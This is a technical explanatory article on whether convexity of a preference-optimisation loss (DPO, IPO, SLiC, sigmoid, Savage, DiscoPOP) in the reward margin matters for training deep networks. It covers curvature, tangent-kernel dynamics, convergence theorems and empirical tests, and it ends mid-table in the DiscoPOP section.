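# Does it matter whether a preference loss is convex in the reward margin when training deep networks?

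## What is the reward margin, and what does it mean for a loss to be convex in it?

Preference optimisation is a stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons between answers. A human or machine rater marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to these comparisons and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Newer methods skip the reward model and minimise a loss directly on a fixed set of compared pairs.

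Each loss in that family turns one number per pair, the reward margin, into a penalty. Researchers have mostly chosen convex penalty functions, whose graphs never bend downwards. Convexity is valued in optimisation because a convex function has no poor local minima where gradient descent could get stuck. But even with a convex penalty function, the training loss of a deep network is generally not convex in the network's weights, so it is not obvious how much the penalty's convexity helps.

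### One preference pair

Take a single prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer. The model in training, usually called the policy and written π, assigns each whole answer a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A frozen copy of the model from before preference training, the reference model π_ref, does the same. Whole-answer probabilities are tiny, so it is easier to work with their natural logarithms. Suppose they are these:

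| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| log π_ref | −40 | −38 |
| log π, after some training | −38 | −41 |
| Change | +2 | −3 |

The log-ratio difference ρ is the first change minus the second:

ρ = log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] = 2 − (−3) = 5.

The reward margin is z = βρ, where β is a positive constant. For example, if ρ = 5 and β = 0.1, then z = 0.5. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so ρ and z are initially 0 for every pair.

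The margin measures movement relative to the reference, not how the policy ranks the two answers. If training had only reached log-probabilities of −39.5 for the chosen answer and −38.5 for the rejected one, ρ would be 1 and the margin would be positive, but the rejected answer would still be about 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one under the policy.

The margin is the difference between two rewards, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed why. They began with the standard RLHF objective, which maximises

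E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the reward of answer y to prompt x and the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers, a measure of how far the policy has drifted. The best policy for a given reward has a closed form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is too large to compute in practice. Solving for the reward gives the reward implicit in the policy, r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

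Next comes a model of the rater. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, sets the probability that the chosen answer wins to σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function. The awkward term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference, and what remains is exactly z. Maximum likelihood then means minimising

f(z) = −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)),

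the logistic loss. This is direct preference optimization (DPO). In the example the loss falls from 0.69 at the start to 0.47 at z = 0.5, where the implied probability that the chosen answer wins is 0.62.

For one pair, the gradient of the loss is f′(z)·β·∇ρ, where ∇ρ is the direction in weight space that raises log π(chosen) and lowers log π(rejected). The function f affects the gradient only through its slope, which weights the pair. For DPO the size of that weight is σ(−z), which is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.38 at z = 0.5, and 0.95 at z = −3, for a pair that has gone badly wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that giving every pair the same weight instead can make the language model degenerate. Equal weighting amounts to using f(z) = −z, which is convex, so convexity alone does not make a loss usable.

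### Replacing the logistic function

The function f in f(z) need not be logistic. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats reward learning as binary classification, where the task is to predict which of two answers the rater chose. The natural loss for that task counts errors, but it is flat except for a jump, so statisticians have long replaced it with convex approximations. Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO) takes any such approximation f and minimises the average of f(βρ) over the preference pairs. The global minimiser of this average is the policy that RLHF would reach with a reward model fitted under the same f.

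GPO also requires f′(0) < 0. Every pair starts at z = 0, so this condition ensures that the loss initially favours a larger margin on every pair. If f is convex, its slope never decreases as z increases, so f′(z) ≤ f′(0) < 0 at every negative margin. A pair that has moved the wrong way therefore gets at least as much corrective weight as it had at the start. Without convexity, the slope at zero does not constrain the slope at other margins.

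Two other well-known methods fit the scheme. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses a squared loss. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss from support vector machines. The table gives these losses and four more as functions of z.

| Loss | f(z) | Slope f′(z) | Convex in z? |
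|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | −1/(1 + e^z) | Yes |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 2(z − 1) | Yes |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | −1 below z = 1, 0 above | Yes |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | −e^(−z) | Yes |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | −e^z/(1 + e^z)² | No |
| Ramp | (1 − z)/2, clipped to lie between 0 and 1 | −1/2 between z = −1 and z = 1, 0 outside | No |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | −2e^z/(1 + e^z)³ | No |

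The GPO versions slightly simplify the original losses. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) states the IPO loss as (ρ − 1/(2τ))², with τ a positive constant. Setting β = 2τ turns this into (βρ − 1)²/β², which has the same minimum as the GPO version and differs from it only by a constant factor. The same paper notes that, because the loss measures movement from the reference model rather than ranking, a policy can bring the IPO loss on a pair to zero and still rank the pair wrongly. This happens when the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability more than 1/(2τ) above that of the preferred answer. With β = 0.1, that threshold is 10.

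For SLiC, the original loss differs more from Tang and colleagues' version. The loss in *SLiC-HF* (2023) is max(0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)), where δ is a constant, plus a cross-entropy term that keeps the model close to its fine-tuned starting point. Their version adds a reference model inside the hinge and omits the cross-entropy term.

Some preference methods have no margin in which a loss could be convex. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) examined 33 methods and reduced 25 of them to a common form: a difference of scores, a weight that depends only on the prompt, and a function applied to the result. Some of the 25 use a different score from DPO's. SimPO, for instance, divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length and drops the reference model. GRPO, one of the eight exceptions, is a reinforcement learning method that normalises rewards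 within a batch, so the weight on a pair depends on which other answers are in the batch. It is therefore unclear what convexity in the margin would mean for GRPO.

### Four properties of shape

A loss is convex in the margin if its slope never decreases as z grows; where the second derivative exists, this means f″(z) ≥ 0. The logistic loss is convex because its slope rises from −1 towards 0. The sigmoid loss is not convex, because its slope falls from close to 0 at very negative z to −1/4 at z = 0 before rising back towards 0. A badly ordered pair at z = −3 therefore gets a weight (the size of the slope) of 0.95 under the logistic loss but 0.045 under the sigmoid loss.

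A monotone loss never rises as the margin grows, so gradient descent on a pair's loss never pushes its margin down. The logistic loss is monotone, but the squared loss rises past z = 1, where gradient descent pulls the margin back down. IPO uses this fixed target deliberately, because the logistic loss keeps pushing the margin up without limit. Papers sometimes use the term loosely. Gaikwad, for example, requires a strictly monotone function but lists IPO among the methods that meet the requirement.

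A loss is smooth if its slope changes at a bounded rate, without jumps. The logistic loss is smooth, with f″ never above 1/4, while the slope of the hinge loss jumps from −1 to 0 at z = 1. A loss has bounded slope, or is Lipschitz, if |f′(z)| never exceeds some fixed number. The hinge loss has bounded slope, since |f′| is at most 1. The exponential loss does not. Its slope at z = −10 is about −22,000, so a single pair there would outweigh the rest of its batch in the gradient.

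A loss can have some of these properties without the others. The exponential loss is convex and monotone but lacks a bounded slope and smoothness, while the sigmoid loss has every property except convexity. So if training fails under a non-convex loss, the cause may be something other than the lack of convexity.

One link between boundedness and convexity is strict, though, and it concerns the height of the loss rather than its slope. A bounded, non-constant loss on the whole line cannot be convex:

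- If f is not constant, it takes different values at some two points, and the straight line through those two points of its graph is not flat.
- A convex f lies on or above that line everywhere outside the interval between the points, and in one direction the line rises without limit, so f does too.

The sigmoid, ramp and Savage losses all stay between 0 and 1, so none of them is convex. Yet Tang and colleagues include the Savage loss in their table of convex losses. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos introduced it in 2008 in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification*. They gave up convexity to make the loss bounded, and they wrote that it is not convex. Their formula has e^(2z) where GPO has e^z, but that only rescales the horizontal axis.

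The slip is easy to understand, because the Savage loss is concave only below z = −log 2, or about −0.69. With β = 0.1, a pair reaches that region once the policy has moved about 7 units of log-probability towards the rejected answer. Near the start of training the loss looks thoroughly conventional. Tang and colleagues analyse that early phase with a Taylor expansion,

f(z) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)·z + ½f″(0)·z².

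The linear term raises margins. When f″(0) is positive, the quadratic term penalises margins away from zero and so holds the policy near the reference model. Its strength relative to the linear term depends on β·|f″(0)/f′(0)|. Convexity over the whole line is a poor guide to how a loss behaves at the start of training. The ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| is 1/2 for both the convex logistic loss and the non-convex Savage loss, but 0 for the convex hinge loss, which is a straight line around z = 0.

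Tang and colleagues use a theorem about convex losses to argue that every loss in their table recovers the right preference at its minimum. This conclusion holds for the Savage loss, but it needs a different proof because the Savage loss is not convex. The experiments on GPO variants also include a non-convex loss, although they appear to compare only convex ones.

### Four things that may be called convex

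The word attaches to several different objects in this literature. The property discussed so far belongs to f, a function of a single number.

A loss that is convex in the margin need not be convex in the network's weights, because the margin is a nonlinear function of the weights. A toy network with two weights and margin z = w₁w₂ shows this. Under the logistic loss, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give z = 1 and a loss of 0.31, but their midpoint, (0, 0), gives a loss of 0.69. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Convexity in the margin does carry over to the parameters if the margin is a linear function of them, up to a constant. This is true of a policy that, unlike a language model, stores one free score per whole answer and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, as in the three-answer toy problem that Tang and colleagues use for illustration.

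An objective may also be convex in the policy's probabilities. The negated RLHF objective is an example, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities and the KL divergence is convex in them. The DPO loss is derived from the same objective but is not convex in the probabilities. When the chosen answer's probability is fixed and β ≤ 1, the loss is a concave function of the rejected answer's probability. A proof that relies on convexity in the probabilities therefore does not carry over to DPO just because the logistic loss is convex in the margin.

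Finally, an f-divergence has a convex generator g. It measures the distance between two distributions by averaging g of their probability ratio, and the KL divergence is the case g(t) = t log t. f-DPO replaces the KL divergence in the RLHF objective with another f-divergence. This changes the implicit reward, and therefore the definition of the margin, but f-DPO still applies the same logistic function to the margin. The f in its name refers to the divergence, and the convexity of g doesn't determine whether the preference loss is convex in its margin.

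Hand-designed losses were usually convex in the margin. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, describe the usual practice as "manually crafted convex loss functions". They had GPT-4 propose new losses in code, trained a model with each, and fed the scores back to GPT-4 for the next proposal. The loss they singled out from about a hundred candidates, DiscoPOP, blends the logistic and exponential losses and has a non-convex region, which they report as a surprise. A deep network makes the problem non-convex in the weights whatever f looks like, so this result might seem unsurprising. But f affects the weights only through its slope f′(z), and convexity in the margin restricts that slope.

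## If the network makes the problem non-convex anyway, can the loss's shape still matter?

The argument for ignoring convexity in the margin is that a deep network's training loss is non-convex in its weights, whatever f is. Deep networks train well anyway, so on this argument convexity can't be the reason, and an f that is non-convex in the margin only adds one more non-convexity to a problem that already has many.

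The network does make the problem non-convex, even when the loss is convex in the network's output. In *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) studied squared loss, which is convex in this sense, on networks with one output and one hidden layer of at least two ReLU units. A ReLU passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero. They proved that if the data points are distinct and no linear model fits them exactly, the training loss has infinitely many local minima that are worse than the best solution. To show this, they set the weights so that every hidden unit receives a positive input on every training example. The network then computes a linear function, and small changes to the weights keep it linear, so the best linear fit is a local minimum. Weights further away fit the data better by using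 the kink in the ReLU. The proof also covers units whose slopes on either side of zero differ only slightly. Since linear models fit few real datasets exactly, a convex loss almost never guarantees that every local minimum of a practical network is a global one.

Machine learning researchers argued about convexity long before preference optimisation existed. In *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun (2007) complained that his field had come to regard convexity as a virtue in any new model, when it was often a limitation. He argued that hard tasks need deep architectures, which "inevitably lead to non-convex loss functions". On one cluttered image dataset, a support vector machine, whose training problem is convex, had an error rate of 43.3%, compared with 7.8% for a convolutional network.

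LeCun was arguing against the restriction to convex models, though, and by "loss function" he meant the training loss as a function of the weights. Some of the networks in his results used cross-entropy, which is convex in the outputs. The lowest error on the cluttered images, 5.9%, came from removing the convolutional network's last layer and training an SVM on the features underneath, which is a convex problem. So his results support non-convex architectures but provide little evidence about the choice of f.

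He also cited a paper that did change f, *Trading Convexity for Scalability* (Collobert, Sinz and colleagues, 2006). It replaced the SVM's hinge loss with a ramp loss, which is flat for badly misclassified examples. An SVM has to store its support vectors, which under the hinge loss include every misclassified training example. The ramp loss removes the worst of these. On a digit-recognition set with 10% label noise, both losses gave 0.5% test error, but the ramp loss cut the number of support vectors from 3,317 to 601. On a larger dataset, Adult, the number fell from 11,347 to 4,588, with errors of 15.1% and 15.0%. When started from a solution fitted to part of the data, training with the ramp loss was more than twice as fast as ordinary SVM training on the digits and more than four times as fast on Adult.

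An SVM's score is linear in its weights, so the ramp loss was the only source of non-convexity in that experiment. It did no harm, but the training method handled non-convexity more carefully than plain gradient descent does. Each round replaced the concave part of the loss with a straight line and solved the resulting convex problem. In the accuracy comparison, the first round was the ordinary hinge-loss SVM. Collobert and colleagues therefore showed that a non-convex loss can be useful, but not that the loss's shape is irrelevant. Their support-vector counts suggest that the shape matters.

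### Margins that are linear in the weights

A loss that is convex in the margin is also convex in the weights when the margin is linear in them, as in the toy policy with one free score per answer. A more practical example is a reward model that trains only a final linear layer, the reward head, on top of a frozen language model. If φ(x, y) is the frozen model's feature vector for answer y to prompt x, and θ is the reward head's weight vector, the reward is θ·φ(x, y) and the margin is θ·[φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)].

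Another is a log-linear policy, which gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)). The normalising sum cancels from the margin, just as Z(x) does in DPO. If the reference policy has the same form with weights θ_ref, then

z = β(θ − θ_ref)·[φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)].

For either model, every convex f gives a training loss with no poor local minima. This result relies on sums of convex functions being convex, and summation does not preserve weaker properties in the same way.

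Suppose a model has a single weight w, three pairs have margin w, and a fourth has margin −4w. Under the sigmoid loss, no individual pair has a local minimum, because its loss keeps falling as its margin grows. Yet the total loss over the four pairs has a local minimum of about 1.95 near w = −0.28, although the total approaches 1 as w grows. If training starts at w = 0, where the total is 2, gradient descent moves to the local minimum.

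In this example, the logistic loss has a single minimum, near w = −0.11, where three of the four pairs have a negative margin. Convexity ensures that gradient descent can find the lowest loss, but the lowest loss may not give the best ranking.

### Two sources of curvature

In a deeper model the margin is a nonlinear function of the weights. The gradient of one pair's loss is still f′(z)∇z, and differentiating it once more gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

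∇²L = f″(z)·∇z∇zᵀ + f′(z)·∇²z.

The part with f″ is the loss-curvature term. Along a direction v in weight space it contributes f″(z)(∇z·v)², which has the same sign as f″. If f is convex, this term is positive semidefinite, so it never contributes negative curvature. The part with f′ is the network-curvature term. It comes from the margin's curvature in the weights, can have either sign, and is zero if the margin is linear in the weights.

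The two-weight network z = w₁w₂ shows how the network-curvature term can make a convex loss non-convex in the weights. The gradient ∇z is (w₂, w₁), which is zero at the origin, so the loss-curvature term vanishes there. The matrix ∇²z has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The logistic loss has f′(0) = −0.5, which makes the Hessian's eigenvalues +0.5 and −0.5. The loss therefore curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another, so the origin is a saddle point. The same is true for any f with f′(0) < 0, whether or not f is convex.

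The choice of f matters away from the origin. At the weights (2, −1) the margin is −2, so the pair is in the wrong order. The table gives the loss's curvature at that point along its gradient, which is the line gradient descent follows there.

| Loss | Loss-curvature term | Network-curvature term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | +0.525 | +0.705 | +1.230 |
| Sigmoid | −0.400 | +0.084 | −0.316 |

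The network is the same in both rows. Under the logistic loss, both terms are positive, so the gradient shrinks as the pair improves. But the sigmoid loss contributes negative curvature that outweighs what the network adds, so the gradient grows as the pair improves. Non-convexity in f thus adds to the network's non-convexity along the direction in which the pair has to move.

The balance between the terms shifts during training because the network-curvature term is proportional to the loss's slope, f′. With squared loss, the slope is zero when a pair is at its target, z = 1, but f″ is still 2, so only the loss-curvature term is left. With logistic loss, as the margin grows, f′ and f″ shrink at the same rate, so neither term necessarily dominates.

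### How the loss moves the margins

The Hessian describes one point in weight space. To see what f does over a whole run, it helps to follow the margins. Take n pairs with margins z₁, …, zₙ and let L be their average loss. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rate −(1/n)Σⱼ f′(zⱼ)∇zⱼ. The chain rule then gives the rate at which each margin changes:

dzᵢ/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ f′(zⱼ), where Kᵢⱼ = ∇zᵢ·∇zⱼ.

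The matrix K is the tangent kernel. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) gives the same relation for single steps of ordinary fine-tuning, where the change in an output is roughly minus the learning rate times the loss's slope times a kernel entry. The loss f determines the slope f′(zⱼ), which sets how strongly pair j contributes to the update. The network determines Kᵢⱼ, which sets how much that contribution affects pair i. If Kᵢⱼ is negative, improving pair j makes pair i worse.

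Some of what follows holds for every f. The average loss changes at the rate −(1/n²)Σᵢⱼ f′(zᵢ)Kᵢⱼf′(zⱼ), which is never positive, because K is a matrix of inner products. With small enough steps, then, even a non-convex loss goes down throughout training. (Step size is a separate matter, and curvature limits it.)

Convexity adds more if K stays constant during training. Assume also that K is invertible, and let z* be any set of margins one would like to reach. Measure the distance to it by D = (z − z*)ᵀK⁻¹(z − z*). Differentiating D cancels K:

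dD/dt = −(2/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − zᵢ*) f′(zᵢ) ≤ −2[L(z) − L(z*)].

The inequality is the definition of convexity, applied to each pair. Since L never rises, integrating from the start of training to time t gives

L(z(t)) − L(z*) ≤ D(0)/(2t).

The training loss therefore approaches the lowest value that any set of margins could give, wherever training began.

A similar calculation compares two runs with margins z and z̃. The squared distance between them, again measured with K⁻¹, changes at the rate −(2/n)Σᵢ(zᵢ − z̃ᵢ)(f′(zᵢ) − f′(z̃ᵢ)). If f is convex, its slope never decreases, so each product in the sum is at least zero and the runs never move apart. The effect of an early disturbance, such as an unlucky batch, therefore cannot grow. Where f is non-convex, the slope can fall as the margin rises, and nearby runs can separate.

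A small example shows what this can cost. Take a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at zero. Ten pairs have margin w₁, and an eleventh has margin w₂ − 2w₁. The pairs are compatible, since the weights (1, 3) give all eleven a margin of 1. The margins are linear in the weights, so K is constant. (K is not invertible here, because ten pairs are identical, but the same bounds hold with distances measured between the weights.)

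Under the logistic loss, the ten pairs at first outweigh the eleventh in the gradient, and the eleventh pair's margin falls to about −1.8. By then the ten pairs' margins have risen and their weights in the gradient have shrunk to about 0.22, while the eleventh pair's weight has grown to 0.86. Its margin then starts to rise, and eventually all eleven margins become positive.

Under the sigmoid loss, the eleventh pair's margin starts to fall in the same way, but its weight in the gradient also falls, always faster than the other pairs' weights. The margin therefore goes to minus infinity, and the average loss approaches 1/11 instead of 0. If the eleventh pair is mislabelled, leaving it misranked may be the better outcome. Either way, the result depends on f, even though this model has no network non-convexity.

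Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient, so the update depends less directly on f. Malladi and colleagues approximate the early phase of Adam as sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. Under this approximation, the update for a single pair depends only on the sign of the slope, so logistic and sigmoid losses would give the same update. In a larger batch, the optimiser takes the sign after summing over pairs, so the relative sizes of the slopes still affect how much each pair influences the update. Changing the shape of f can therefore still matter under Adam, although multiplying f by a constant makes little difference.

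### What the convergence theorems need from the loss

Several theorems about neural networks assume a loss that is convex in the output. The clearest are about deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a chain of matrices with no nonlinearity between them. A small example is the network z = w₁w₂. With squared loss and a target of 1, its training loss is (1 − w₁w₂)², which is not convex in the weights, but all its local minima are global. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same function as an illustration. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that all local minima are also global for linear networks with one hidden layer and squared loss, under some conditions on the data, as *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) recounts.

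In *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, Laurent and von Brecht (2017) extended this to any number of layers and any loss that is convex and differentiable in the output. They showed that every local minimum is global if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers.

Laurent and von Brecht's proof uses convexity only at the end. Most of it shows that, for any differentiable loss, the gradient with respect to the product of the matrices is zero at every local minimum in the weights. Convexity then implies that this zero-gradient point is a global minimum. They note that the result holds for any differentiable loss whose zero-gradient points are all global minima, and Yun and colleagues proved a more general theorem under the same weaker condition.

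But the weaker condition applies to the total loss over the dataset. In the example with margins w and −4w, each pair's sigmoid loss satisfies the condition because its slope is never zero, but the total does not. For a researcher who wants the condition to hold on every dataset, choosing a convex f is much easier than checking each total.

Differentiability matters as well. Laurent and von Brecht give a two-layer counterexample using the convex but kinked function |x| + max(0, 1 − y) − 1. The resulting objective has a local minimum with value 0, although its global minimum is −1. The hinge loss is also convex but kinked, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't rule out saddle points. In a linear network with three or more layers, setting every matrix to zero always gives a zero gradient.

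The known guarantees for nonlinear networks rely on extreme width. In 2018, Chizat and Bach proved one such guarantee for networks with one hidden layer. They described the network by the distribution of its hidden units. The output is linear in that distribution, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the distribution. Gradient descent moves the individual units, which is still a non-convex problem. But they showed that with infinitely many units and a suitably spread-out start, if gradient descent converges, it converges to a global minimum. The proof relies centrally on the loss being convex in the output.

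Tangent-kernel results instead use the limit of infinite width, where K does not change during gradient descent if the random starting weights are suitably scaled. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) summarises earlier work showing that training a sufficiently wide, fully connected network is then equivalent to kernel regression, a classical method that is linear in its parameters. The bounds from the previous subsection apply in this limit.

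A fast rate of convergence in the tangent-kernel setting does not actually need convexity. It is enough to have the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which asks the squared gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss:

‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μ(L − L*), with μ > 0.

Under this condition the gap shrinks exponentially. The condition holds for squared loss if the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above some λ > 0. The squared gradient norm in the weights is then at least (λ/n²)Σᵢ f′(zᵢ)². Since f′(z)² = 4f(z) for squared loss, the sum equals 4n times the average loss, which gives the condition with μ = 2λ/n. The network determines λ, and f only has to have a steep slope wherever the loss is high.

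Convexity is neither necessary nor sufficient for the condition. The non-convex function x² + 3sin²x satisfies it. The logistic loss is convex but fails it over the whole line, because at large margins f′(z)² shrinks faster than f(z). The logistic loss still has the slower 1/t guarantee derived above.

The sigmoid loss has a slope of size f(z)[1 − f(z)]. On a correctly ordered pair, that is at least half the loss, so the sigmoid loss does about as well there as the logistic loss. On a badly misordered pair, f(z) is close to 1 and the slope is close to zero, so the gradient is very weak even though the loss is near its maximum. No convex loss with f′(0) < 0 has this problem, since its slope at negative margins is at least as steep as at zero. A non-convex loss that stays steep at negative margins would also avoid it. So for convergence proofs of this kind, where a loss is non-convex matters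 more than whether it is non-convex at all.

### How close real training comes to these cases

Real language models are not infinitely wide, so how well these results apply to them depends on how close K stays to constant in practice. Malladi and colleagues tested this for fine-tuning. They define kernel behaviour as training in which the change in the network's output is close to its linear approximation and the output's gradient with respect to the weights stays close to its value before fine-tuning.

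They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a masked language model trained to fill in missing words, on 14 classification tasks phrased as fill-in-the-blank prompts. They used 16 or 64 examples per label and drew five training sets for each task and size. They then compared fine-tuning with a kernel method built from the pretrained network's gradients.

The kernel method consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks, and on 8 of those fine-tuning consistently showed kernel behaviour. With 16 examples per label, the kernel scored 88.3% on the sentiment task SST-2, against 89.0% for fine-tuning by gradient descent. On the question-classification task TREC, it scored 56.0% against 80.3%. On tasks where the gap was only 3 percentage points with a prompt, the gap was as large as 16 points without one.

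Malladi and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand, and the one for linearity is lenient because the linear approximation only had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning. What they call "kernel behaviour" can therefore include a good deal of nonlinearity.

They also considered LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weight matrices and trains small low-rank additions to them. They proved that if full fine-tuning by gradient descent shows kernel behaviour, then LoRA of sufficiently high rank has nearly the same kernel. Any guarantee that convexity in the margin provides for full fine-tuning would then carry over to LoRA. The theorem doesn't apply if full fine-tuning is far from kernel behaviour.

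*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. It also shows that penalizing movement away from the pretrained model can keep fine-tuning in the linear regime. In preference losses, β also restrains the policy, but it acts through the policy's probabilities, which is not the same as keeping the weights close to their starting values.

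K probably changes more during preference training than in the tasks Malladi and colleagues studied. Preference training typically uses thousands of pairs, and its outputs are log-probabilities of whole answers rather than scores for a few label words. With β = 0.1, a pair reaches a margin of 1 only after its log-ratio difference has changed by 10. The constant-kernel guarantees should be most reliable early in a run and less reliable once the policy has moved far.

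Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, measured whether training looks convex in the weights, regardless of K. They trained the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and pretrained the language models BERT and GPT-2, each with AdamW (a version of Adam) and with stochastic gradient descent plus momentum.

Their local test checks at each step whether a straight-line extrapolation from the current weights overestimates the loss at the previous weights, which never happens with a convex function. On average, the CIFAR-10 and GPT-2 runs passed throughout. The BERT runs alternated between passing and failing, and the ImageNet runs failed.

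Their global test is closer to what convergence proofs use. It compares the weights at each step with x*, the endpoint of an earlier run, through the ratio

Σₜ ∇F(xₜ)·(xₜ − x*) / Σₜ [F(xₜ) − F(x*)],

where F is the training loss. For a convex loss the ratio is at least 1. A ratio between 0 and 1 still supports the usual proofs with a weaker bound (a ratio of 0.1 makes it ten times worse), but a negative ratio breaks them.

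| Training run | Convexity ratio |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AdamW | Consistent with convexity |
| CIFAR-10, gradient descent with momentum | Above 0.5 |
| BERT, both optimisers | Between 0.1 and 1 |
| GPT-2, both optimisers | Negative |
| ImageNet, both optimisers | Negative |

In the GPT-2 run, the closest to a modern language model, the loss looked convex from one step to the next but not over the run as a whole. Tran and colleagues also found little more support for smoothness, the assumption that usually replaces convexity in proofs about deep networks. The gradient often changed by 10³ to 10⁶ times the size of the step, too much for the standard bounds to be very informative.

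Yet convex theory can predict some features of training surprisingly well. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared a bound for stochastic gradient descent on convex, non-smooth problems with loss curves from language-model pretraining. Under a common schedule that holds the learning rate constant and then lowers it to zero, the loss drops suddenly when the lowering begins, and so does the bound. The bound also implies that the best learning rate for the cosine schedule is about twice the best rate for the constant-then-lower schedule, and that both should fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the training length. Both predictions match earlier experiments. Schaipp and colleagues then used the theory to choose schedules and learning rates for models with 124 million and 210 million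 parameters, and report noticeable improvements.

This agreement doesn't show that the parameter landscape is convex. The theory is for plain stochastic gradient descent, while the experiments used Adam or AdamW. The comparison concerns the shape of the loss curves, with the bound's constants set to 1. The sudden drop also depends on the gradients not shrinking to zero during training. A loss with a different slope might change that condition, whether or not it is convex.

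The two sets of findings may conflict less than they appear to. Tran and colleagues found that an inequality the convex proofs rely on failed for GPT-2. Schaipp and colleagues tested a prediction of such a proof, and a prediction can be right even if the assumptions behind it are wrong. Real training seems to resemble a convex problem in some respects, but not closely enough for the convex guarantees to apply.

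More importantly for preference losses, none of these experiments compared a convex f with a non-convex one. Language model pretraining normally uses cross-entropy, which is convex in the logits. When training looks nearly convex, that may be partly because of this convexity, and the resemblance might weaken under a non-convex loss.

A convex loss f gives a deep network no global guarantee, but the shape of f still matters. A preference pair contributes no gradient where the slope f′ is zero, however good the network is. A non-convex loss can have zero slope at a finite margin even though the loss is lower at other margins, as DiscoPOP does at its local minimum.

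## What shape does the DiscoPOP loss have, and how did it train?

DiscoPOP's shape came from GPT-4's repeated attempts to beat earlier scores, not from anyone's design. Lu and colleagues started the search with the code and scores of four existing losses (logistic, squared, hinge and a pairwise version of the KTO method). GPT-4 proposed each new loss with a name, a short rationale and code. The researchers trained a model with the loss only if its code passed a basic test.

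Each run began with the same 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, already fine-tuned on example conversations, and made two passes over about 7,000 preference pairs, which took only about 100 optimiser steps. β stayed at 0.05 throughout, and the prompt to GPT-4 included this value. GPT-4 also graded the trained models' answers to the 80 multi-turn questions in MT-Bench on a scale from 0 to 10.

A loss's formula is a better place to look for why it works than GPT-4's rationales, which are weak evidence because GPT-4 sometimes misread the scores. In one run, a logistic loss with an added offset scored 7.71, below the hinge loss's 7.88, but GPT-4 described it as better.

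### The formula and its dip

DiscoPOP blends the logistic and exponential losses:

f(z) = [1 − σ(z/τ)]·log(1 + e^(−z)) + σ(z/τ)·e^(−z), with τ = 0.05.

The loss is almost purely logistic at clearly negative margins and almost purely exponential at clearly positive ones. The switch is abrupt because τ is small. The exponential's share rises from 5% at z = −0.15 to 95% at z = 0.15. At β = 0.05, these values correspond to ρ = −3 and ρ = 3.

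GPT-4's code applied the blending sigmoid to ρ, so changing β would have changed the shape of the loss as a function of z. Lu and colleagues introduced τ to prevent this, and the two versions agree at β = 0.05. The formula appears three times in their paper, twice with a sign error. The version above matches the code.

The trouble near zero comes from a mismatch in height. At z = 0 the logistic loss is 0.69 and the exponential loss is 1, so switching from one to the other means climbing about 0.31 within a narrow band. Differentiating the formula shows the effect:

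f′(z) = [σ(z/τ)(1 − σ(z/τ))/τ]·[e^(−z) − log(1 + e^(−z))] − [1 − σ(z/τ)]·σ(−z) − σ(z/τ)·e^(−z).

The first term comes from the switch, and the other two are the weighted slopes of the two component losses. At z = 0 the three terms are +1.53, −0.25 and −0.50, so f′(0) ≈ +0.78. The table gives further values, calculated from the published formula at β = 0.05.

| ρ | z | DiscoPOP loss | DiscoPOP slope f′(z) | DPO slope f′(z) |
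|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.50 | 0.974 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
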